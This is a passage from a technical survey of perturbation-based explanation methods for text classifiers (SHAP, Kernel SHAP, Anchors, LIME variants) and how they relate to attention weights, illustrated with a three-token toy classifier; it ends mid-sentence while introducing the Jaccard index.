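SHAP starts from a rule for dividing a payment among people who worked together, which the economist Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953. Tokens join the text one at a time in some order, and each gets credit for the change in the output when it joins. Because the credit depends on the order, the Shapley value is the average over all orders. In the version that Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, adapted to classifiers, the value of token $i$ in a text of $n$ tokens is

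$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\Big[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\Big]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all tokens, $S$ runs over the subsets without token $i$, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the tokens in $S$ come before $i$. Three tokens have six possible orders. *Film* comes first in two of them and changes the score by 0. It comes last in two and changes the score by −0.40. In the other two it comes second, and it changes the score by −1.25 after *wonderful* and by +0.71 after *dull*. The average over the six orders is −0.22. The same calculation gives +1.32 for *wonderful* and −0.70 for *dull*.

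These values add up to 0.40, the score of the whole text minus the score of the empty text. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy and prove that no other additive attribution combines it with two others they consider desirable. The leave-one-out scores add up to −0.06, so they are not shares of the 0.40.

Exact calculation is out of the question for a real review, because 179 tokens have more than $10^{53}$ subsets. One way to estimate the values is to sample a limited number of orders. Kernel SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, instead fits a linear model to sampled subsets, as LIME does, but with weights that make the coefficients converge on the Shapley values:

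$$\pi(S)=\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}$$

The formula gives the empty text and the whole text infinite weight, which forces the fitted model to match the classifier exactly on both. With three tokens, the other six subsets all have the same weight, so this exact match is the only difference from the simplified LIME above, and the two sets of scores differ by only 0.01. In longer texts the scores can differ much more, because Kernel SHAP gives a subset of one token, or of all but one, far more weight than a subset of half the tokens. LIME's weight falls steadily as more words are removed.

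The SHAP library also offers a grouped variant, which suits text because neighbouring words often belong together. It arranges the tokens in a tree, divides the credit between the two largest groups, then divides each group's share between its two parts, and so on. The results are Owen values, which SHAP's *Exact explainer* page describes as Shapley values applied recursively to groups. If *wonderful* and *dull* form a group, the calculation uses only the four orders that keep them next to each other, and the scores are −0.20, +1.31 and −0.71. When the calculation stops early to save model calls, some credit stays with a whole group and its members share it. According to SHAP's *Partition explainer* page, this is reasonable for a stretch of text but often undesirable for tabular data.

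| Method | *film* | *wonderful* | *dull* | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | −0.40 | +0.69 | −0.35 | −0.06 |
| LIME, equal weights | −0.23 | +1.31 | −0.71 | 0.37 |
| LIME, default weights | −0.28 | +1.03 | −0.48 | 0.27 |
| Shapley values | −0.22 | +1.32 | −0.70 | 0.40 |
| Grouped Shapley values | −0.20 | +1.31 | −0.71 | 0.40 |

The signs are the same in all five rows, and *film* always counts slightly or moderately against the label. Leave-one-out differs most because it uses only texts with one token missing, where *film* always takes up at least half of the attention it can. Compared with leave-one-out, the Shapley values give *wonderful* nearly twice as much credit, and they also cover the texts where it stands alone or next to *dull*.

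### Anchors

Anchors gives no scores. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, look for a small set of words that is enough to keep the label, whatever happens to the rest of the text. A set $A$ of words from the text $\mathbf{x}$ is an anchor if

$$\text{prec}(A)=P\big(f(\mathbf{z})=f(\mathbf{x})\;\big|\;\mathbf{z}\text{ contains }A\big)\;\ge\;\tau$$

In this formula, $f$ returns the label, $\mathbf{z}$ is a randomly altered copy of the text that keeps the words in $A$, and the threshold $\tau$ is usually 0.95. The search starts with an empty set. At each step, it tries adding each word to the set, estimates the precision of each resulting candidate from altered copies, and keeps the best one, until the precision is high enough. To reduce the number of model calls, it uses most of the copies to compare the leading candidate with its closest rival until one is clearly better.

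In the three-token text, suppose that each token outside the anchor is removed with probability one half. All four partial texts that contain *wonderful* have a score above zero, so {*wonderful*} has a precision of 1 and the search stops. With {*film*} or {*dull*} as the anchor, only two of the four partial texts keep the positive label. The resulting explanation, that *wonderful* guarantees a positive label, is correct, but it does not show the user that *dull* counted against that label.

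Longer texts usually need anchors with more words. *A Sea of Words* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2022) shows a restaurant review whose anchor is *great*, *not*, *bad* and *fine*. This anchor has a precision of 0.97 and a coverage of 0.12, meaning that 12% of the reviews in the collection contain all four words. The method is meant to choose the set with the widest coverage among those that are precise enough, since an explanation that applies to more texts is more useful. The published code instead searches for the shortest of these sets, because short anchors tend to have wide coverage.

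### What takes the place of a removed word

So far a removed token has simply disappeared, but many implementations put something in its place. Díaz Esteban-Herreros, Muñoz-Valero and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification*, use BERT's mask token for occlusion. The default for Anchors is an unknown-word token. The choice can change the scores, as the three-token classifier shows. The table gives leave-one-out scores for plain deletion and for an unknown-word token whose value is 0 and whose unnormalised attention is either 1 or 5:

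| Replacement | *film* | *wonderful* | *dull* |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (deletion) | −0.40 | +0.69 | −0.35 |
| Unknown-word token, attention 1 | −0.27 | +0.65 | −0.27 |
| Unknown-word token, attention 5 | 0 | +0.57 | −0.06 |

If the replacement has an attention of 5, it takes as much attention from the other tokens as *film* did, so the output doesn't change and *film* scores 0. With more than 5, *film* would score above 0. Each figure correctly measures the effect of exchanging *film* for a particular replacement, but not the importance of *film* in general. The anchor stays the same in this example because a replacement with value 0 can change the size of the classifier's score but not its sign.

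In Lundberg and Lee's definition of SHAP, the output for a subset of words is the classifier's average output over all texts that contain those words, weighted by how common each text is. Nobody can compute this average for real language, so implementations replace the missing words with something fixed. *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification* (Yang, Yin and colleagues, 2023) describes it as common practice to use padding tokens, which normally fill up short texts.

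Fixed replacements and deletions both produce texts that nobody would write. LIME chooses how many words to remove uniformly at random, from one to all of them, so its average copy has lost about half its vocabulary. Lopardo and colleagues warn that the unknown-word token creates meaningless sentences that can fool a classifier. El Zini, Mansour and colleagues suggest in *On the Evaluation of the Plausibility and Faithfulness of Sentiment Analysis Explanations* (2022) that disconnected fragments may mislead models that learned from full sentences. The explanation then partly describes how the classifier behaves on these unnatural texts. Tests in which researchers delete the top-ranked words have the same problem.

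The original Anchors paper tried to avoid this by replacing each missing word with a similar word of the same part of speech, which keeps the sentences coherent. The public code does not include this option, though it can use BERT to fill the gaps. Natural replacements again change what the method measures. If BERT replaces *wonderful* with *great*, the classifier's output will hardly change, and *wonderful* will seem unimportant.

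### The number of model calls, and how much the scores vary

Leave-one-out takes $n+1$ calls to the classifier, or 180 for a 179-token review. For the other methods, the user chooses the number of calls, and the libraries set different defaults. DIANNA's *lime_text*, a wrapper around the LIME code, uses 5,000 perturbed copies of the review, the same number that Mardaoui and Garreau give. For Kernel SHAP, the SHAP library's documentation and Seldon's *KernelSHAP* page both give $2n+2048$ calls, which is 2,406 for this review. The SHAP library's permutation method, which samples orders of the tokens, stops by default after 500 calls, according to a listing by Tessl. One order of 179 tokens takes about 180 calls, so 500 calls cover fewer than three orders.

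Díaz Esteban-Herreros and colleagues used 1,000 altered copies per text for both LIME and SHAP, which they considered well above the default. That number is double the permutation method's limit, but less than half of Kernel SHAP's default and a fifth of LIME's.

These numbers matter because the copies are random, so a second run gives different scores. Ribeiro and colleagues expected LIME to be fairly robust to this, since the weights play down the most heavily altered copies. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) disagrees and argues that users should not overlook the uncertainty in LIME's scores. Yang and colleagues measured the variation for SHAP. They explained a fine-tuned BERT's decisions on 500 restaurant reviews, repeated every explanation with five random seeds and compared the rankings of the tokens:

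| Method | Rank correlation between runs | Shared tokens in the top 5 | Seconds per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP, 25 samples | 0.04 | 0.43 | 1.9 |
| Kernel SHAP, 200 samples | 0.16 | 1.09 | 3.5 |
| Kernel SHAP, 2,000 samples | 0.37 | 2.45 | 33 |
| Kernel SHAP, 8,000 samples | 0.63 | 3.73 | 123 |
| 25 sampled orders | 0.84 | 3.41 | 184 |

With 2,000 samples, close to the usual default, two runs on the same review shared only about half of their top five tokens. Yang and colleagues used the Captum library, and other implementations may be somewhat steadier. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the correlation at 2,000 samples was 0.52. Rankings were less stable for longer texts, and the decline was already clear at 20 tokens. This is probably because many labels depend on just a few words or short phrases, and in a long text a random sample may include too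 few of the combinations that matter.

Users can easily miss this instability. With 25 samples, the average squared difference between two runs was close to zero, even though their rankings had almost nothing in common. Fixing the random seed, as Díaz Esteban-Herreros and colleagues did, makes the result repeatable but no more accurate. A simple check is to run the explanation several times with different seeds and disregard any difference between words that does not persist across runs. Leave-one-out has the advantage of always giving the same scores for the same classifier and replacement, but it still has trouble with words that duplicate each other.

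Mardaoui and Garreau prove that LIME's scores converge to fixed values as the number of copies grows, and Lopardo and colleagues work out these values for a one-layer attention classifier. These values still depend on the kernel width and on what replaces the removed words.

### Words, pieces of words and combinations

LIME and the classifier split text differently. By default, DIANNA's wrapper splits text at every character that is not a letter, digit or underscore, so *isn't* becomes *isn* and *t*, and LIME can remove one without the other. BERT may split a word such as *unwatchable* into several pieces. Occlusion on BERT's tokens then scores each piece separately and runs the classifier on texts that contain partial words.

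Comparing LIME with attention weights therefore requires a rule for combining the attention weights of a word's pieces, such as adding them up or taking the largest. The explanation library ferret avoids this by passing the classifier's token IDs to LIME as if they were words. Both methods then score the same units, but LIME also removes fragments that mean nothing on their own. Repeated words raise a similar difficulty, because LIME gives a word one score when it removes every occurrence together, whereas attention gives each occurrence its own.

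Single scores also hide how words work together. The Anchors paper by Ribeiro and colleagues gives the example of a sentiment classifier and the sentence "This movie is not bad". LIME gave *not* a positive score, which is right for this sentence. But a reader could easily conclude that *not* is a positive word for this classifier, and would then wrongly predict how it classifies "not good". The anchor {*not*, *bad*} shows that the two words count together.

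The problem lies in the scores themselves, not in poor sampling. Suppose a classifier gives the empty text a score of 0, *bad* alone −1, *not* alone 0 and "not bad" +1. Adding *not* changes the score by 0 if it comes first and by +2 if it comes after *bad*, so its Shapley value is the average, +1. Adding *bad* changes the score by −1 or +1, so its value is 0. A second classifier that adds 1 for *not* and 0 for *bad* would have the same Shapley values, but the two would give different scores to any review that contains *bad* without *not*. Taking more samples would not distinguish them, because the information is lost when each word gets a single number.

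Grouped values don't fully solve this, since the tree usually groups neighbouring words rather than the words the classifier combines. Anchors handles combinations better, but it doesn't show how much each word mattered or which words opposed the label.

### Cheaper and more natural perturbations

Most recent work tries to reduce computation or to make the altered texts more natural. To reduce the number of classifier calls, AttentionLIME, a variant in the survey *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), uses the classifier's attention weights to narrow down which words to perturb. Unlike LIME, it therefore needs access to the model's internals. It could also perturb words such as *film* unnecessarily, or miss words that matter despite a small weight. *MAnchors* (2025) speeds up Anchors by storing the rules it finds and adapting them to later texts instead of starting each search from scratch.

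Another approach is to train a second model to predict the scores. Yang and colleagues trained a BERT-based model on 5,000 texts with reference scores from 25 sampled orders. It explains a new text in under 0.05 seconds, about 60 times faster than Kernel SHAP with 200 samples, and gives the same scores each time it is run on the same text. But first the reference explanations must be computed, which takes about 255 hours on one high-end graphics processor at 184 seconds per review, and each new classifier needs a new set. The method is therefore practical for a company that explains thousands of decisions a day, but not for someone who wants to understand a single review.

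*PLEX* (Rahulamathavan, Farooq and De Silva, 2025) needs far less training data, about 400 sentences per class. Its network takes the vectors that a fine-tuned BERT computes for CLS and for each word. It learns to move a word's vector closer to the CLS vector if LIME or SHAP gave the word a positive score, and further away if the score was negative. On four tasks, including sentiment and fake news, its explanations agreed with those of LIME and SHAP more than 92% of the time and were about a hundred times faster to compute. But PLEX needs the classifier's internal vectors, so it does not work through a commercial interface. Agreement with LIME is also no evidence of faithfulness where LIME is wrong, because the network has learned to reproduce LIME's mistakes.

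Language models can write more natural altered texts. LLiMe, which Díaz Esteban-Herreros and colleagues describe, has a large language model generate coherent variations of the text and then fits LIME's linear model to them. This method best avoids broken sentences, but it is among the most expensive. The researchers left it out of their own comparison because running a language model for each of their 5,000 medical abstracts would have cost too much. A fluent rewrite also tends to change several words together, which makes it harder to assign the effect to any one of them.

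### When the classifier is a large language model

If a language model classifies a review by writing the label, leave-one-out can use the probability of that label. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, propose a version that needs no mask token or other fixed replacement. It averages over every token that could have stood in the same place, using the model's own estimate of how likely each one is there:

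$$A_i=\log\frac{P(\mathbf{r}\mid\mathbf{p})}{\sum_{w}P(w\mid\mathbf{p}_{\setminus i})\,P(\mathbf{r}\mid\mathbf{p}_{i\to w})}$$

Here $\mathbf{p}$ is the prompt and $\mathbf{r}$ is the response, which for a classifier would be the label. The sum runs over the vocabulary. $\mathbf{p}_{\setminus i}$ is the prompt with position $i$ left open, and $\mathbf{p}_{i\to w}$ is the prompt with token $w$ in that position. If the model writes "negative" with probability 0.9 for the actual review and 0.3 on average over the alternatives to *waste*, the score of *waste* is $\log 3$, or about 1.1.

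This is close to what Lundberg and Lee's definition requires when a single token is missing. However, the average includes the original token, so predictable words always score low. In "a waste of time", for example, the other words make *waste* easy to guess. If the model gives it a probability of 0.8 in that position, the score cannot exceed $-\log 0.8$, or about 0.22, however strongly the label depends on the word. Shilpika and colleagues tried the method on eight models with seven prompts, all for generating text, so its value for classification is still untested. The method also needs the probabilities of the prompt's tokens, which are easy to get from a model that runs on the user's own computer, but usually not through a chatbot or a commercial interface.

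Interfaces that return only text give the user only a label. For the three-token classifier, that label is "positive" for exactly the four partial texts that contain *wonderful*. If "positive" is coded as 1 and anything else as 0, the equally weighted linear fit gives *wonderful* a score of 1 and the other two tokens 0. These scores no longer show the diluting effect of *film* or the opposing effect of *dull*.

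When a classifier returns only a label, without probabilities, less information is lost for a long review than for a short one. Removing one word rarely changes the label of a long review, so leave-one-out mostly returns zeros. LIME and SHAP remove many words at once, which changes the label more often, and how often it changes when a given word is absent can still provide a graded score. Anchors loses no information because it uses only the label.

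A user can also estimate each label's probability by asking the model the same question repeatedly, with some randomness in its choice of words, and counting the labels. With 100 answers, the standard error is at most 0.05. Doing this for each of LIME's 5,000 copies would take 500,000 calls to explain one decision.

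## What mathematical analysis shows about the two approaches

For a classifier with a single attention layer, attention weights, gradients and LIME scores are all functions of the same few quantities, so it is possible to calculate how they differ. Lopardo and colleagues do this for a one-layer classifier with several attention heads. The CLS token's query sets the attention weights, and a final linear layer turns the weighted average of the value vectors into a score. The classifier labels a text "positive" if its score is above zero.

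With one head, the whole classifier fits on one line. Write $u_t=W_\ell\mathbf{v}_t$ for the number that the final layer $W_\ell$ makes of token $t$'s value vector. In the three-token example, these numbers are 0 for *film*, +2 for *wonderful* and −1 for *dull*. The score is

$$f(\mathbf{x})=\sum_t \alpha_t\,u_t$$

With several heads, the score is the average of the heads' scores, and the formulas below average in the same way.

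### The gradient of a one-layer classifier

The gradient theorem of Lopardo and colleagues, written for one head, is

$$\nabla_{\mathbf{e}_t} f=\alpha_t\left[(W_\ell W_v)^\top+\frac{u_t-f(\mathbf{x})}{\sqrt{d_k}}\;W_k^\top\mathbf{q}\right]$$

Here $\mathbf{e}_t$ is the token's input vector, $W_v$ and $W_k$ turn it into a value and a key, $\mathbf{q}$ is the query of CLS, and $d_k$ is the dimension of a key. A small change to the token's vector changes its value, which gives the first term. It also changes the token's key, and therefore its share of the attention, which gives the second term. More attention to a token raises the score only if its value $u_t$ is above the current weighted average $f(\mathbf{x})$, so the second term contains their difference.

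The same difference appears when a user deletes the token. If the other tokens keep their vectors, the softmax gives

$$f(\mathbf{x})-f(\mathbf{x}_{\setminus t})=\frac{\alpha_t}{1-\alpha_t}\,\big(u_t-f(\mathbf{x})\big)$$

For *film* this is $1\cdot(0-0.4)=-0.40$, its leave-one-out score, which is negative because the value of 0 is below the average of 0.4.

Both expressions contain the factor $\alpha_t$, so attention weights partly reflect what each method measures. Lopardo and colleagues suggest that this explains why attention weights correlate to some extent with gradients, though they warn that the relation may not hold in deeper models. The factor also makes a low attention weight more informative than a high one. In this classifier, a token with almost no attention has almost no effect unless its value is extreme, but a token with a large weight may also have little effect, because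 $u_t$ may be close to the average. Once an encoder mixes the tokens, even a low weight doesn't reliably indicate a small effect, since a word with no weight of its own can still influence the output through its neighbours' vectors.

Attention weights lack everything that comes from $u_t$, including its sign and the effect of the final layer.

### What LIME computes for a long text

LIME is harder to analyse because it averages over thousands of altered texts. Lopardo and colleagues start from Mardaoui and Garreau's proof that the scores converge, in a simplified form for a very large kernel width, where every copy counts equally. For a text with $d$ distinct words, the score of word $j$ approaches

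$$\beta_j=3\left(\mathbb{E}\big[f\mid j\text{ kept}\big]-\frac{1}{d}\sum_{k}\mathbb{E}\big[f\mid k\text{ kept}\big]\right)$$

Each expectation is the average output over the copies that keep a given word. The factor of 3 comes from how LIME chooses the number of words to remove. In the copies of a long text that keep some word $k$, any other word is present about two thirds of the time. Requiring $j$ to be present therefore raises its frequency from about two thirds to one, an increase of only one third, and multiplying by 3 compensates for this.

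The formula shows a limit of LIME itself. LIME averages the classifier's outputs over texts that, even when they keep the word of interest, lack on average a third of their other words. A classifier could treat the complete review quite differently with little effect on the scores, because few of the sampled texts are nearly complete. A narrower kernel gives those texts more weight.

Lopardo and colleagues then calculate these averages for their classifier. Their theorem, for one head and a word that occurs at position $t$, is

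$$\beta_t\approx\frac{3}{2}\left(\alpha_t u_t-\alpha_{h,t}\,u_{h,t}\right)$$

The index $h$ stands for the unknown-word token that replaces removed words. Its value after the final layer is applied is $u_{h,t}$, and $\alpha_{h,t}$ is the attention it would get at position $t$ if it filled the whole text. LIME's score is roughly the token's attention times its value, minus the same product for the replacement token. If the final layer maps a token's value to zero, the token's attention weight does not affect the score.

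The theorem assumes that no word in the text repeats and that the text is long but much shorter than the $T_{\max}$ positions to which it is padded. Values and unnormalised attention must also stay within fixed bounds. The exponent of the error term in the published statement is missing a minus sign, so the printed term would grow with $T_{\max}$. In the proof, the errors shrink like $T_{\max}^{-3/2}$ or $T_{\max}^{\varepsilon-2}$ for a text of $T_{\max}^{\varepsilon}$ tokens.

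The formula needs two further corrections, however. The proof takes a word to be missing half the time in copies that keep some other word, when the correct share is one third, so the leading factor should be 1. The proof also neglects that one word's attention slightly dilutes every other position. At each position the effect is tiny, but over the whole window it adds up to something as large as the score. Including it gives

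$$\beta_t\approx\alpha_t\big(u_t-f\big)-\alpha_{h,t}\big(u_{h,t}-f\big)$$

A simple case confirms this. Suppose a window has 1,000 positions, and every token except one has an unnormalised attention of 1 and a value of 0.4, as does the replacement token. The remaining word has an attention of 5 and a value of 0. The output is 0.3980 with this word and 0.4000 without it, whatever else LIME removes, so LIME must give the word a score of −0.0020. The corrected formula gives −0.0020, while the printed one gives −0.0006, and they still disagree in a longer window. Apart from the factor, the two formulas agree when the output is near zero or when the replacement attracts as much attention as the original word.

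Each token's LIME score is still an affine function of its attention weight (a multiple of the weight plus a constant). But the multiple is different for every token and can be negative, so the rankings by attention and by LIME can differ completely. For the three-token text with plain deletion, where the replacement's term is zero, the corrected formula gives −0.20, +0.48 and −0.28. LIME's default settings give −0.28, +1.03 and −0.48. The signs match but the sizes do not, though a three-token text is very different from a long text in a much longer window.

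Lopardo and colleagues also compared their formula with LIME's output. They report a very good match over five runs on a negative film review of 99 tokens, which included repeated words. Over the whole test set, the vector of differences between the two had an average length of 0.808. The review filled more than a third of the 256-position window, so it fell outside the theorem's conditions, and the match does not show which formula is right in general.

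The classifier that Lopardo and colleagues analyzed is much simpler than BERT, with one layer, no skip (residual) connections and no further non-linear steps after attention. Skip connections would be easy to add to the analysis because they are linear. More layers would be harder to add, because approximation errors can build up from one layer to the next and value vectors no longer belong to single words. For a classifier with six layers and six heads, the researchers could only measure the relation between attention and LIME's scores. On one negative review, the correlation between LIME's scores and the average attention in the first layer was −0.42, or 0.67 using the absolute values of LIME's scores. This fits the idea that attention contains some information about the size of a word's effect and none about its direction, though the result comes from a single review.

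### When different weights give the same output

*On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) calls an attention head's weights identifiable if the head's output determines them uniquely. If very different weights would have produced exactly the same output, some of the information in the weights has no bearing on the decision.

A head's output at one position is $\mathbf{a}T$. The row $\mathbf{a}$ holds the $n$ attention weights, and the matrix $T$ has one row per token, the value vector mapped back to the model's full width. A value vector in BERT has $d_v=64$ numbers, so no more than 64 rows of $T$ can be independent. In a text with more than 64 tokens, some rows are combinations of others, and there are changes $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ to the weights for which

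$$\boldsymbol{\delta}\,T=\mathbf{0},\qquad\text{so that}\qquad(\mathbf{a}+\boldsymbol{\delta})\,T=\mathbf{a}T$$

These changes form a space of at least $n-64$ dimensions, called the null space. Requiring the weights to keep summing to 1 removes at most one more dimension. The weights must also stay positive, but the softmax makes them all strictly positive to begin with, so any small enough change keeps them positive. For a film review of 179 tokens, the weights of a BERT head could therefore change in at least 114 independent directions without affecting anything later in the model.

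In the three-token classifier, each token's value is a single number, so three tokens are enough for different attention weights to give the same score. Adding any multiple of $(-3,1,2)$ to the weights does not change the score. For example, the weights 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 give $0.4\cdot2-0.4=0.4$, the same score as 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, but *film* goes from having the highest weight to having the lowest.

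The same reasoning explains why one-layer classifiers allow so many alternative sets of attention weights, such as the one in which Jain and Wallace moved the peak from *waste* to *was*. Keeping only the final score is a much weaker requirement than keeping a head's entire output. It imposes one condition on the weights, and the requirement that they sum to 1 imposes another, which leaves $n-2$ free dimensions for a text of $n$ tokens. How far the weights can move depends on the tokens' values. If a single token has an extreme value and the score is equally extreme, nearly all the weight has to stay on that token. A BiLSTM spreads information across positions, so many tokens may have similar values, in which case the weight can move freely among them.

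Brunner and colleagues propose to remove the part of the weights that has no effect. Their effective attention is

$$\mathbf{a}^{\perp}=\mathbf{a}-\text{Proj}_{\text{null}(T)}\,\mathbf{a}$$

where the projection is the component of $\mathbf{a}$ that lies in the null space. In the three-token example the result is 0 for *film*, 0.16 for *wonderful* and −0.08 for *dull*. *Film* disappears, as it should. The signs agree with the values here only because the score is positive, and they would all flip for a score of −0.4. In a real head, whose output is a long vector with no single direction for "positive", a negative entry is harder to interpret still.

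On Wikipedia passages of up to 128 tokens, effective and raw attention in BERT were identical below 64 tokens, and their correlation fell as the passages got longer. Effective attention lacked raw attention's large weights on the separator token SEP in the middle layers and its sharp peak on punctuation in the last layers. This agrees with Kobayashi and colleagues' findings from vector lengths. Like their scores, effective attention describes only one step of the computation.

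*More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues, 2021) argues that Brunner and colleagues overlooked how a head produces its weights. The weights come from products of queries and keys, which also have 64 numbers each in a standard head, and this size limits which sets of weights are possible. For each film review of 66 to 128 tokens, Bhardwaj and colleagues built 1,000 alternative weight matrices that gave the same output, but the head could not have produced any of them. They conclude that attention weights are more identifiable than the earlier proof implied, though possibly still not unique.

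The objection matters more for determining whether this head could have distributed its attention differently than for explaining the decision. The part of the weights in the null space has no effect on the output, whether or not the head could have produced that part separately.

Bhardwaj and colleagues also designed classifiers with more identifiable weights. In one design, each value vector has 512 numbers instead of 64, and the model adds the heads' outputs instead of joining them end to end. The weights were then unique for texts of up to about 380 tokens. With keys of the usual size, accuracy on film reviews was 87.7%, compared with 80.3% for the standard design, so making the weights unique didn't reduce accuracy on this task. But unique weights still have no sign and don't account for the effect of the final layer.

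Naim and Asher (2024), in *On explaining with attention matrices*, try to keep effective attention readable as shares by removing only changes that preserve the sum of the weights. They call the result efficient attention. In the three-token example, it is 0.33, 0.36 and 0.31, which add up to 1 and rank *wonderful* narrowly first. Efficient attention can be negative, although Naim and Asher present a proof that it never is. If the original weights in the same example were 0.01, 0.01 and 0.98, the efficient attention of *wonderful* would be −0.13.

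They make a better point about non-uniqueness in classification. A review may contain several passages that would each justify the label, so different attention weights can give the same prediction. This is a property of the review and not necessarily a defect of attention.

Weights can also differ between two trained models that do the same job. In a talk on their theorems, Lopardo and colleagues show a one-layer model that counts how often each letter occurs in a string. Training can produce two very different solutions that both perform well. In one, matching letters get high weight, so a reader can guess the task from the heatmap. In the other, each position puts about 40% of its attention on itself and spreads the rest almost evenly, regardless of the letters, so a reader evidently can't tell from the weights how the model does the task.

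### Which scores are Shapley values

Shapley values have guaranteed properties, such as a score of zero for any token that never changes the payoff. Attention-based scores would share these properties if they were Shapley values. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021) argue in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* that attention flows can be Shapley values but attention weights and rollout cannot.

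The argument that attention weights are not Shapley values takes the total attention as the payoff to be divided among tokens. Each attending token distributes weights that sum to 1, and if a token it attends to is absent, that token's share goes to the rest. Every attending token therefore adds 1 to the total, whichever others are present, so each has a Shapley value of 1. Attention weights that differ between tokens cannot equal these values.

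The result depends heavily on that payoff. Any list of numbers is a list of Shapley values for some game, because one can always define a group's payoff as the sum of its members' numbers. The claim that attention weights are not Shapley values for any game is therefore too strong. Users want to know whether a score is a Shapley value for the classifier's output. In the three-token example, the attention weights are not, because *film* has the largest weight but a negative Shapley value.

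Ethayarajh and Jurafsky treat attention flow as a game in which the players are the tokens of one layer and the payoff is the total flow through them. They calculate the flow once, for the complete network, and count each token's outflow as its contribution regardless of which other tokens take part. Each token's Shapley value therefore equals its outflow.

*Attention Flows for General Transformers* (Metzger, Hahn and colleagues, 2022) disputes a step in the proof. Tokens in the same layer have no direct connection, but their flows may have to share limited capacity further along. Suppose two tokens can each send 0.5 to a third position that can pass on only 0.5. The total flow is then 0.5 whether one token contributes or both do. Fairness requires a value of 0.25 for each token, but a maximum-flow algorithm may assign the full 0.5 to one of them. Metzger and colleagues instead calculate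 a separate maximum flow for each token and define the payoff as the sum of these flows. Each token then gets 0.5, although only 0.5 can flow in total. They acknowledge that the result is trivially a Shapley value.

Neither version explains much about the classifier's decision, because the payoff is an amount of attention and leaves out the value vectors and the output layer. In the three-token example, *film* still ranks first, even though its score is a Shapley value. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky recommend attention flow as a supplement to gradients, and they note that the payoff does not reflect whether the prediction is correct.

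Leave-one-out uses only one of the many comparisons averaged in a token's Shapley value, the one where all other tokens are present. In a text of $n$ tokens, that comparison has a weight of $1/n$ in the average. The two methods agree if each token contributes a fixed amount regardless of the other tokens, but in general they do not.

### What one score per word cannot determine

Perturbation methods measure the classifier's output, so they avoid the main weakness of attention. But they reduce a very large number of outputs to one score per word, so two classifiers can have the same Shapley values and still behave differently, as with "not bad".

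Shapley values may not even show whether removing a word raises or lowers the score. Suppose a second version of the three-token classifier adds 1 to the score of every partial text with exactly two words. The Shapley values stay the same, because each token gains 1 in the orders where it is added second and loses 1 in the equally many orders where it is added third. Yet removing *wonderful* lowers the original classifier's score from 0.40 to −0.29 and raises the second one's from 0.40 to 0.71.

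Any method that scores each token with a weighted sum of the classifier's outputs on partial texts will give the same scores to some different sets of outputs. Leave-one-out scores, Shapley values and LIME's coefficients for a fixed set of perturbed copies are all such sums (for LIME, because a least-squares fit is linear in the outputs). A text of $n$ tokens has $2^n$ partial texts but only $n$ scores, so there are at least $2^n-n$ linearly independent ways to change the outputs without changing any score.

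This argument assumes that the classifier could be any function of the words present. If each word contributes a fixed amount, leave-one-out, LIME and SHAP all recover that amount exactly, apart from sampling error and the effect of LIME's small regularization penalty. The more the words interact, the less a user can infer from their scores about any particular change to the text. A user with a specific question, such as whether removing *wonderful* would change the label, can answer it by running the classifier once more on the edited text.

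### Whether attention is needed for this purpose

Bastings and Filippova approach the dispute by considering what the explanation is for. In most papers that use attention as an explanation, the goal is to find which input words mattered most for a prediction, and the implied user is a developer who needs a faithful answer. Bastings and Filippova see no argument for using attention for this goal and user, because other methods address the question directly. They also find it ironic that researchers check attention against gradient-based scores, since anyone who trusts those scores enough to use them as the standard could use them as the explanation.

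The formulas for the one-layer classifier support this position. The weight $\alpha_t$ is already a factor in both the gradient and the effect of deleting a token, which also include the value and the final layer. Someone who has the gradient therefore gains little from looking at the weight separately.

Even if attention is the wrong tool, this argument does not make a general case for perturbation or show that any alternative is fully reliable. Bastings and Filippova compare attention with gradient-based methods, methods that pass relevance backward through the layers, and occlusion. They leave out LIME because it takes more computation, and they do not endorse any particular method. They also accept that altered inputs may mislead the classifier, and that a list of word scores is an explanation only in a very narrow sense.

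Bastings and Filippova exempt several uses of attention from their criticism. Researchers who study what attention heads do, or who train heads to follow grammatical structure, have good reason to look at the weights. Classification may also be an unfavourable test of attention, since random attention weights barely reduce a text classifier's accuracy, while uniform weights badly damage a translation model. Even in translation, gradient-based scores matched words to their translations better than attention did. The last exception is showing people attention weights to help them with a task. In one study that Bastings and Filippova cite, people finished a task faster when they saw weights learned under human supervision than when they saw random or unsupervised weights. For that purpose, whether the highlighted words help the reader matters more than whether the model relied on them.

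## Studies of agreement between explanation methods

The formulas that link attention weights to gradients and LIME hold for a one-layer classifier. For a BiLSTM or BERT, researchers measure the relation instead. They score the tokens behind a single classifier decision with several methods, compare the rankings, and average the results over many texts. The comparison doesn't require a known correct explanation, which makes these studies easy to run but hard to interpret. This disagreement also troubles people who use explanations at work. In interviews for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 84% of them said they encountered it day to day.

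### Two measures of agreement

Kendall's tau compares two complete rankings. For a text of $n$ tokens,

$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

where $C$ is the number of token pairs that both methods put in the same order and $D$ is the number they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated ones give about 0. A tau of 0.3 means that the methods order 65% of the pairs the same way.

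In the three-token classifier, attention ranks *film* first, *wonderful* second and *dull* third. Ranking tokens by the size of their leave-one-out scores swaps the first two, so two of the three pairs match and tau is 0.33. Attention and Shapley values match on only one pair, so tau is −0.33. If the signs are kept, so that the most negative token comes last, tau is −0.33 for leave-one-out and 0.33 for Shapley values. The treatment of signs can therefore reverse the result when attention is compared with a signed method.

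The Jaccard index compares only the $k$ highest-ranked tokens. If $A$ and $B$ are the two sets,

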